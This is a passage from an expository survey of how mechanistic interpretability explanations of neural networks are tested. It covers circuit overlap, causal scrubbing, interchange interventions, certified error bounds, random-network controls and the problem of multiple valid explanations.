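Li and Subramani asked whether circuits describe a task or only individual examples of it. They extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, in five models. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 89 per cent of an example's circuit typically also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But the circuits for different tasks were so similar that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

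Circuits made of neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating them harmed performance on their own task far more than on other tasks, but typically only 4 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. Explaining one addition problem neuron by neuron may therefore explain little about another.

These figures come from one of the two discovery methods that Li and Subramani used. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and MLP blocks that shared only 23 per cent of their combined parts. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. So the choice of method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. Outperforming random sets of connections is a much easier test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits outperformed every one of 100 random sets of the same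 size.

### Training a model to have small circuits

In a November 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers with nearly all weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer possible explanations of what it does.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records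 which kind it was, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

The most convincing evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Nobody had built this failure into the test, and it would be hard to predict from a wrong explanation of the mechanism.

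These circuits are also usually easier to separate from the rest of the model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, of which the circuit uses only a few. A description of the bracket circuit therefore leaves out most of its components' connections, which may matter in other programs.

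*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models had explanations of their own, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

### Causal scrubbing

Holding irrelevant parts at their averages is a fairly gentle test, and the averages may be values that never occur. In the XOR network, h2 is always 0 or 1, but its average is 0.25. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, uses real activations instead. The researcher starts with an explanation that specifies which parts matter and which of their values mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues summarise the two requirements:

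1. If the explanation treats two values of a part as equivalent, swapping them must not harm performance.
2. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on other inputs must not harm performance.

The researcher makes all the permitted swaps at random and measures the loss. If the loss hardly rises, the model doesn't depend on any distinction that the explanation leaves out.

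According to explanation A, h1 means the same thing whenever at least one input is on, so its value for any of those inputs can come from (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1), where h1 is 1, 1 and 2 respectively. The output for (0,1) should be 1, but one time in three it is 2. The output for (1,1) should be 0, but two times in three it is −1. The average loss rises from 0 to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 of a network that always outputs 0.5. Explanation B permits swapping h1 only between (0,1) and (1,0), where h1 is 1 in both cases, so the loss stays at 0.

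Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. To check the first requirement, they forced each part to take only two values, and the circuits still worked on some tasks but not others. One part of the bracket circuit needs three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Describing it as "inside a list or not" would fail for the same reason that "OR" fails for h1. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than ablation with averages.

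The strictest form of causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, so one part can send different values to different later parts. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks, and a path can go through or skip each of them, so there are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths even without counting attention heads separately.

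### An interchange intervention on the XOR network

Causal scrubbing checks that swaps the explanation permits preserve the network's performance, while an interchange intervention also checks swaps that should change the output. An interchange intervention requires an explanation written as a small program, a list matching each variable in the program to a part of the network, and a pair of inputs. The researcher copies a value from the network's run on one input into its run on the other, makes the same change in the program, and compares the network's output with the program's.

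Copying h2 from the run on (1,1), where it is 1, into the run on (0,1), where h1 is 1, makes the network output 1 − 2 = −1. In explanation B, s is 1 and c is now 1, so B correctly predicts 1 − 2 = −1. In explanation A, OR is 1 and AND is now 1, so A incorrectly predicts 1 − 1 = 0.

This table shows every combination that copying can produce:

| h1 | h2 | Network | Explanation B | Explanation A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
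| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A is right in the first three rows, which occur on ordinary inputs, but off by exactly 1 in each of the last three, which occur only when someone intervenes. Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the explanation agree. If we copy h2 between every possible pair of inputs, B scores 16 out of 16 and A scores 10 out of 16.

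If we care only whether the output is above or below 0.5, the network and A agree in all six rows, and both explanations score 100 per cent. Which explanations pass therefore depends on the tolerance, and if it is below 1, only B passes.

The tolerance should depend on how the output is used. If a program reads it as yes or no, A is a good explanation and simpler than B. If another layer adds it to other numbers, as in a transformer's residual stream, the difference between 0 and −1 could matter and A would be misleading.

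A's errors occur only in states the network never reaches by itself. Accepting them is reasonable if the explanation only has to account for ordinary behaviour, but not if people will use it to edit the network or predict what an ablation will do. Accepting them is also risky for a language model, because nobody can list all the states that unusual inputs might produce.

An explanation that matches a network under all the corresponding interventions is a causal abstraction of it. Potts had the theory of causal abstraction in mind when he argued that labelling neurons leaves the hard part undone. Passing this test shows that the explanation's variables play the same causal roles as the parts of the network they stand for, within the chosen tolerance. More than one explanation can pass, as A and B show, and nobody can try every intervention on a large model.

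### Axioms for an explanation with several steps

Most networks work in more than two steps, and small errors in each can add up. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, wrote axioms that test an explanation one step at a time. The inputs to the test are the network, an explanation with the same number of steps, and two translations. One turns activations into the explanation's terms, and the other turns those terms back into activations. For every step:

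1. Running the explanation from the beginning up to this step gives the same values as the network.
2. Running only this step of the explanation, on the network's own previous values, gives the same values as the network.
3. Replacing everything in the network up to this step with the explanation leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing only this step with the explanation leaves the final output unchanged.

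Each condition must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, where ε is the tolerated error rate. The second and fourth conditions can hold while the first and third fail. For example, if an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 1 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on 10 per cent. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known earlier analysis of a network for modular addition had checked the steps separately but not together.

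Explanation A satisfies the first two axioms on all four inputs, because h1 is above zero exactly when OR is 1. It fails the other two because its terms, though accurate, contain too little information to run the network. To put the explanation back into the network, the second translation has to turn "OR is 1" into a single value for h1. A value of 1 changes the output for (1,1) to −1, and a value of 2 changes the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) to 2. At best, A is wrong on a quarter of the inputs.

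Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms on a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true. The checks take little compute and need no labelled data, because they compare the explanation with the network rather than with the right answers. The researchers consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they leave open which explanations people can understand.

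*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adds length to the requirements. The best explanation is the shortest one that describes each part in enough detail to reconstruct it to within a tolerance ε. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any neuron, but nobody could reconstruct the neuron from it. Explanation A gives h1's values 1 and 2 the same label, so the best single reconstruction is 1.5, which is off by 0.5. If ε is at least 0.5, A's description of h1 qualifies and is shorter than B's, but if ε is smaller, only B's qualifies.

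### Sampling error and certified interventional fidelity

Researchers can test only a sample of inputs and interventions, so a good score may be partly luck. An explanation that fails on one intervention in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests in a random sample.

Asiaee's method, published in July 2026, attaches a guaranteed margin of error to such scores. The researcher first specifies which inputs the claim is about, which interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. For n random tests with n fixed in advance, a standard bound says that the true average lies within this distance of the measured one, except with probability δ:

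√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 95 per cent confidence, 100 tests give a margin of about 14 percentage points. A margin of 5 points takes 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 18,000.

This bound fails if a researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. He also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and corrects for this by giving those tests less weight in the average. Intervals that adapt to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simpler ones.

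For circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the average recovery was between 96 and 97 per cent. It took 102 tests to certify that the largest circuit recovered at least 90 per cent, and 357 tests to certify at least 95 per cent. With so few tests needed, researchers have little excuse for omitting a margin of error from their scores.

The guarantee covers only the kind of intervention that the researcher chose. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. He then copied some of their activations from one image's run to another's and checked whether the original and simplified networks still agreed. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures can be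 statistically sound, but reporting only the first would give a much too favourable impression of the simplified network.

The method also can't settle whether 87 per cent was the right faithfulness for the IOI circuit, because the dispute is about what to measure. More samples would only make the estimate for each measure more precise. Asiaee says that his method reliably estimates a causal quantity but doesn't establish that the chosen explanation captures the network's causal structure.

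### Proofs from an explanation

A proof can eliminate sampling error. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues called this approach compact proofs in 2024. It starts with the network's weights, an explanation and a precisely defined set of inputs. The proof uses the explanation to group the inputs into a manageable number of cases, then establishes the worst possible outcome in each.

Suppose we extend the XOR network to 20 inputs, with h1 still the number that are on and h2 the number on beyond the first. The output, h1 − 2·h2, is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 or less otherwise. Confirming this by trying every combination of inputs would take 1,048,576 runs. Explanation B reduces this to 21 cases, because only the number of inputs that are on matters.

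In a trained network, the 40 weights from the inputs to the two neurons won't all be exactly 1. If each is within 0.01 of 1 and k inputs are on, each neuron is off by at most 0.01·k. The output is then off by at most 0.03·k, because h2 counts double. With one input on, the output is at least 0.97. With two on, it is at most 0.06, and with more it is lower. Checking 40 weights and 21 cases therefore proves that the network is on the right side of 0.5 for every input.

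If the weights are only within 0.1 of 1, the output with two inputs on could be as high as 0.6. The proof no longer covers the 190 inputs of that kind, so it guarantees 99.98 per cent accuracy if all inputs are equally likely. The network may still get all 190 right. If each input's weight into h1 equalled its weight into h2, most of the errors would cancel and the output would stay below 0.2, but proving that would take a more detailed explanation.

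A pass guarantees a minimum level of performance on every input in the set. It is evidence of understanding only if the proof is short and the bound is still good, because trying all million inputs would also be a proof but wouldn't require understanding the network.

Worst-case error bounds can become useless in deep networks. If an error of 0.001 could double at every layer, the bound would exceed 1 after ten layers, even if the real errors almost always cancelled.

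### Can the tests keep up with larger models?

The main objection to this programme is that the computing power it needs and the length of its explanations both grow with the model. In causal scrubbing, the number of paths multiplies with every layer. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they expect complex behaviours in stronger models to have extremely large circuits even under favourable assumptions.

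The first reader to reply to Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that the world is very detailed, AI models absorb a lot of that detail, and no person can hold it all. The reader added that looking up only what is relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is reliable only if no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. Backup heads are a practical example, because they do nothing until another part fails but can affect whether a circuit looks necessary.

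One answer, which Gao and colleagues suggest, is to train a sparse model to imitate an existing model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. As a first step, they connected sparse models to an ordinary one with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, applying the translated change to the ordinary model made it much more likely to close the string with the other mark. Limiting the explanation to a few tasks would reduce both drawbacks, but it doesn't answer the reader's worry about hidden structure outside those tasks.

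Another answer is that researchers can learn from small models what to look for in large ones. The forum version of *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives the long-term aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. This would help with larger models only if they use the same mechanisms. Ordinary models also made the bracket mistake, which is encouraging, but it is only one case.

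Part of the work also grows more slowly than the objection implies. The number of random tests needed for a given margin of error doesn't depend on the size of the model, although the compute needed for each test does. This helps with estimating average scores but not with finding rare failures, which takes more tests the rarer the failures are.

Another reader who replied to Gao's post suggested that researchers may be able to automate much of the work. That is more plausible now than it was in December 2025, because Tigges and colleagues have since used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write the descriptions. Agents could also propose circuits, run interchange interventions and search for counterexamples. The resulting explanation might pass every test in this section but be a million lines long. Another program could use it to check the model for hidden behaviour. For people to understand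 the model too, someone would have to shorten the explanation, and the shorter version would have to pass the tests again at whatever tolerance its readers can accept.

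## Tests that wrong explanations also pass

Passing a test is good evidence for an explanation only if wrong explanations usually fail it. Suppose half of the explanations that researchers propose are right, and right ones always pass. If wrong ones pass 5 per cent of the time, an explanation that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being right. If wrong ones pass 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before the test. The score looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure separately how often wrong explanations pass.

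### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis did not correct for the number of tests, and at the usual significance threshold, about 50 out of 1,000 tests on noise will succeed.

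*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks. A researcher runs the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question, usually because its weights are random, and sees whether the analysis still produces an explanation. In the paper's first example, some activations of a BERT model with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive. The correlation disappears after correcting for the number of tests. Harder cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

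One study trained a linear probe for sentiment on each layer of the real BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the real model all did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can presumably learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews even if the network has learned nothing.

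The test behind this comparison is simple:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If 7 of 100 match it, p is 8/101, or 0.079, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT than from the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent the tokens and remains after they pass through random layers.

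A third experiment used place names and a small language model, Pythia-160m. Before the first layer, a linear probe on the token vectors already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. When the researchers kept those vectors and randomised the rest of the model, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model clearly outperformed the randomised copies by the end, so its layers do add something. But a comparison with guessing would have attributed to the layers geographic information that was already in the token vectors.

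The right random control depends on the claim. Randomising everything except the token vectors tests what the layers contribute. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit noise. Goodfire's random-direction baselines use a trained network, so they can show that neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but not that training produced the features described.

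### Readable features in untrained language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders. It compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several random versions of each. One version was the model before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One of these also replaced the token vectors, while the other kept them. The paper also included a control that should fail, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

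They trained autoencoders on all these models and sampled 100 features from each. A language model described each feature based on the passages that activated it most. It was then given new passages with some tokens highlighted and judged whether the highlighting matched the description.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control with changing vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so scores that separate trained from random versions of a small model may not do so for a large one.

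Variance explained didn't reliably separate the models either. Loss recovered wasn't useful for the comparison, because a random model predicts text so badly that the autoencoder has no performance to preserve.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens a feature responded to, which Heap and colleagues measured with entropy. A feature that is active only on the word "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. For example, one feature in layer 24 of a randomised model responded most strongly to the word "tasks", whether the text was about cryptocurrency or mitochondria, while a feature in layer 8 of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority"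 in the names of economic development bodies.

High entropy alone is not enough, because the control with changing vectors had the highest entropy and its features made no sense. The better sign is a feature that responds to many different tokens and still has a description that predicts its responses. Some of the trained model's features met both conditions.

| Measure | Did it separate trained from random networks? |
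|---|---|
| Sentiment probes on BERT | Not at any layer |
| Part-of-speech probes on BERT | Only at the middle layers |
| Location probes on Pythia-160m | Yes, by the final layers |
| Description scores for autoencoder features | Partly in small models, barely in the largest |
| Variance explained by autoencoders | Not reliably |
| Entropy over tokens | Yes, increasingly in later layers |

The descriptions from the random networks can be true. A feature that is active on "tasks" does detect the word "tasks". But this does not show that the network learned to detect the word, or that it uses the feature for anything.

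It is fairly easy to see how a random network could have such features. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few active features, each with a strength z and a direction d:

x = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …

If the next step multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is z1·(W·d1) + z2·(W·d2) + …, which has the same strengths along new directions. An autoencoder can therefore still find any sparse structure that was in the text. In toy experiments, random networks with ReLUs also seemed to preserve or sharpen this structure, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

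Language may be an unusually hard case because words appear in the input as rare and distinct patterns. Researchers who trained autoencoders on chess-playing transformers found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily appear in the input the way words do.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

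A random-network control can't help when the network does compute the function in question and the dispute is about how. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example was a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

A search through every subset of one network's neurons and connections found 85 circuits that still got XOR right every time with the rest of the network deleted. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of 536 ways that fitted the activations at every step, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

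They also started from the other end, with two algorithms for XOR:

- Check that at least one input is on, and that they are not both on.
- Check whether only the first input is on or only the second is on.

For each algorithm, researchers searched for groups of neurons that could serve as its intermediate steps in interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

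The two algorithms are closely related to the two hand-built XOR networks from earlier sections, whose hidden neurons detect different things. We can tell which description of those networks is right by looking at their activations, but both algorithms passed the standard test on this trained network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one way to match an algorithm. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

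Some of these totals count what is effectively the same explanation many times. If a network has seven connections that make no difference, alone or together, including or excluding each one gives 128 perfect circuits. But irrelevant connections can't explain why two different algorithms pass, and the true totals are higher because the searches were incomplete.

These are also toy networks, and nobody can run the same search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as 0 or 1, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They don't claim that large models must have the same problem, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why.

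Preferring the simplest explanation, a common suggestion, can still leave more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input x is 0 or 1, two neurons a and b both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. The circuit containing only a reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does the circuit containing only b. The two circuits are equally small, and exchanging a and b leaves the network unchanged, so no rule about simplicity can distinguish them.

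Extra interventions show which explanation is correct. If we set a to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that leaves out a predicts 0. The same experiment on b refutes the explanation that leaves out b, so only the explanation that includes both neurons remains. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle single out its value, and here the extra interventions make the explanation identifiable. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining explanations.

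### When the translation does the work

Interchange interventions need a way to match the explanation's variables to the network's activations. This was easy in the hand-built XOR network with two hidden neurons because each variable was one neuron. If a variable might be spread over many neurons, researchers first apply a function, called an alignment map, that separates the variable from the rest of the layer's activations. They then swap the variable's value and reverse the function. They usually train the alignment map to make the interventions succeed.

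Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that does the task. The proof needs five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
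3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gets the task right.

A wrong explanation can pass a test that uses a flexible map to match it to a network's activations, because the map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a layer only stores the two inputs of XOR unchanged, and later layers compute XOR from them. A wrong explanation is that this layer computes OR and AND. A flexible map can compute OR and AND from the stored inputs and put the results in two separate places. If a researcher then changes the value of AND, the map looks up the output that the explanation predicts and returns activations that make the network produce it. The explanation passes even though the layer never computed OR or AND.

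These tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings, but the theory permits such stories when the maps are unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues tried to find such a map in practice, because a proof that one exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Their main language task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the previous section. The explanation they tested was that the model first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. With a flexible enough map, Pythia models with random weights matched this explanation on 100 per cent of interventions. The two smallest models never learned the task, and after full training they matched the explanation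 less well than they had with random weights.

Maps limited to rotations and reflections of the activations gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so a linear map may also perform part of the computation.

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is good reason to think that the network represents the relevant features as directions, but they offer no general rule for how flexible a map should be. In other cases, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes some years earlier and never settled it.

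Testing on new material can help expose a wrong explanation if the material differs from the training data in a relevant way. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps generalised to new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. A lookup table for the training names would fail in this way, but a map that had found the model's record of word order should also work with new names.

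The strictest option is to allow no map and match each variable directly to a set of neurons. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already the natural units, researchers could use this option much more often, which would be an advantage of his view. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, on a small network that compared pairs of inputs, this option generally gave the worst match, so it can rule out explanations that pass with a looser map. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer, since all 159 matches in the trained XOR network used sets of neurons.

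### Checking the tests on systems with known answers

Testing whether a metric rejects wrong explanations requires explanations known to be wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems for which people already agree on a good high-level account. For example, the ideal gas law summarises a box of moving particles, and an instruction set summarises the transistors of the 6502, a 1970s processor. For each system, they wrote out the accepted explanation, how it maps to the details, and one or more broken versions. They scored both the accepted and broken versions with more than thirty metrics.

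Metrics that compared only outputs were unreliable. So were metrics that compared how sensitive the outputs were to each input, and measures of information and of similarity between representations. Some of these metrics assigned large errors even to correct explanations. The metrics that changed something inside the system and checked the effects did best.

The researchers also built six harder cases, in which the wrong explanation matched ordinary behaviour perfectly or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy caught two of the six. It missed the others partly because it compares only the final outputs, which can match even when the explanation is wrong about the steps in between, and partly because it never intervenes on the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

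Suppose a network's output is 1 when exactly one of two neurons, a and b, is on. If b is off on every test input, the output always matches a. Turning b on would flip the output, but the test never does this, so an explanation that mentions only a will pass every swap of a's value.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues propose a metric called causal abstraction error. It sets randomly chosen variables in the network to new values, makes the corresponding changes in the explanation, and compares the results. It also disturbs the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, which should change nothing if the explanation is correct. The metric caught all six wrong explanations, but it missed two when the disturbances were left out.

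For most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one, but rare errors took more to detect. For a small transformer that ranks the numbers in a list, the wrong explanation differed from the right one only when the first number was the smallest. The chance of that is 1 in 2 for a random list of 2 numbers and 1 in 15 for a list of 15, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list.

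The result strongly supports testing explanations with interventions rather than by comparing outputs, but it is weaker evidence for the new metric. The same people designed the metric and the six cases, all of which it catches. Wrong explanations designed by someone else would be a better test. In eight of the ten systems, the explanation left nothing out, so disturbing omitted parts could not affect the result. The metric also takes the map as given, and Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues accept that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

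### Networks with a planted algorithm

The ranking transformer was the only neural network among the ten systems. Its weights came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer that runs it exactly, so its algorithm was known from the start. The models in InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, were instead each trained to follow a chosen circuit, so their weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

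When researchers plant a known algorithm in a network, they can check whether a method finds it and whether a test rejects an algorithm that isn't there. A method that fails on a transformer compiled from a ten-line program is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

A method's success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so every connection in the network has a purpose. Trained models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to have many connections that are only interference. A method that treated every connection as meaningful might do perfectly on Tracr's networks and badly on Haiku. Compiled networks also lack the backup parts that complicate ablation in trained ones, unless someone adds them. InterpBench reduces the difference in connections, but its models still learned a circuit that a person had chosen, and ordinary training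 has no such target.

Knowing the algorithm planted in a compiled transformer doesn't prove that every other explanation is wrong. A search like the one on the XOR network might find many explanations that pass the same test, including the planted one.

### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Some differences between explanations are harmless. "It adds the inputs" and "it multiplies each input by 1 and sums the results" can both be true of a neuron, because one is a more detailed version of the other. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that no single explanation is correct for every purpose, but that which explanation does best is objective once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of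 error.

The competing explanations in the XOR searches have the same purpose and level of detail, but they disagree about what particular neurons do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think a network has one ideal explanation, can accept all of these results, since that explanation may exist even if current tests can't identify it. But anyone who claims to have found it needs evidence that rules out the others.

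The other reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues take this seriously and don't insist on a unique explanation. If researchers only want to predict or steer a model's behaviour, two explanations that do this equally well are equally good. They add that people who want to understand the model may still want a single explanation, which current tests don't guarantee.

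But usefulness often depends on the details that the tests leave open. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour well may fail when someone uses it to change the network. In the network where a and b both copy the input, suppose the output is a harmful behaviour and an engineer has the explanation that mentions only a. The explanation predicts the behaviour perfectly, but when the engineer switches off a to stop the behaviour, b still produces it.

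A claim that explanations are useful also needs controls. If a steering method based on neuron descriptions works, researchers should check that it doesn't work just as well when the descriptions are shuffled among the neurons.

### What a claim of full interpretability should report

Each of these problems suggests something to publish alongside the score:

1. What the same method scores on networks with random weights, and which parts of the network stayed as they were. The random networks should be of similar size to the real one.
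2. What deliberately wrong explanations of similar length score, such as descriptions assigned to the wrong neurons or an algorithm with one step changed.
3. How flexible the map between explanation and network is, how the score changes with a simpler map, and how well the map works on inputs unlike those used to fit it.
4. What happens when researchers disturb the parts that the explanation leaves out.
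5. How many rival explanations they tried, and which of them passed.
6. Whether the method recovers a planted algorithm in a network that has some of the redundancy and overlap of a trained one.

Most of these checks take little enough compute to run even on large models. Rotating the activations at random, shuffling labels and randomising a single block require no retraining, and 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual significance threshold. Disturbing the leftover parts takes about as much compute as any other intervention.

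The fifth item is the hardest to do thoroughly, because nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but it is the easiest to report honestly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested two algorithms as explanations of their XOR network, and both passed. If they had tested only one, they would have seen a perfect score and no sign of a problem.

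## Reasoning tasks: from measurements to algorithms

Which algorithm a network uses matters more for problems that take several steps than for XOR, because two methods that agree on the problems in a test can fail on different new ones. The choice may not matter much for XOR, since two correct algorithms give the same answers on all four possible inputs. Researchers have looked for the algorithms used by puzzle-solving networks, tiny networks that do arithmetic and commercial language models. Their explanations are most complete for the tiny networks.

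### A puzzle solver with two modules

Guan Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network with 27 million parameters that solves hard Sudokus, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) doesn't write out its reasoning. It keeps two sets of activations, a low-level state zL and a high-level state zH, and updates them repeatedly:

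zL ← fL(zL, zH + x), several times

zH ← fH(zH, zL), once

Here x is the puzzle, and fL and fH are small transformers. After a few of these cycles, the model produces a complete answer from zH. It can then start another round from its current states, up to a total of 16 rounds. The design is modelled on the brain, with slow planning in the high-level module and fast, detailed work in the low-level one.

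To see whether training had produced such a hierarchy, Wang and his co-authors computed the participation ratio, a soft count of the directions in which activations vary, across 100 Sudokus. In HRM, it was 30.22 for the low-level state and 89.95 for the high-level state, which is 2.98 times as high. The participation ratio also rises in the mouse cortex, by a factor of about 2.25, from sensory areas to areas that combine information. The researchers suggested that the model had discovered a fundamental principle of how brains are organised and that this might explain its success, but they stressed that the evidence was only correlational.

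As a control, the two ratios were also measured in an untrained copy of HRM with random weights. They were 42.09 and 40.75, so the difference in the trained model came from training and not from the architecture.

The high-level ratio also grew as the researchers increased the number of puzzles from 10 to 100, while the low-level ratio stayed about the same. They interpreted this as flexible capacity, but much simpler behaviour would also produce this growth. A module that stored one vector for each puzzle, with all the vectors equally long and mutually perpendicular, would have a participation ratio of 9 for 10 puzzles and 99 for 100, even if it did no reasoning.

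### Taking the hierarchy apart

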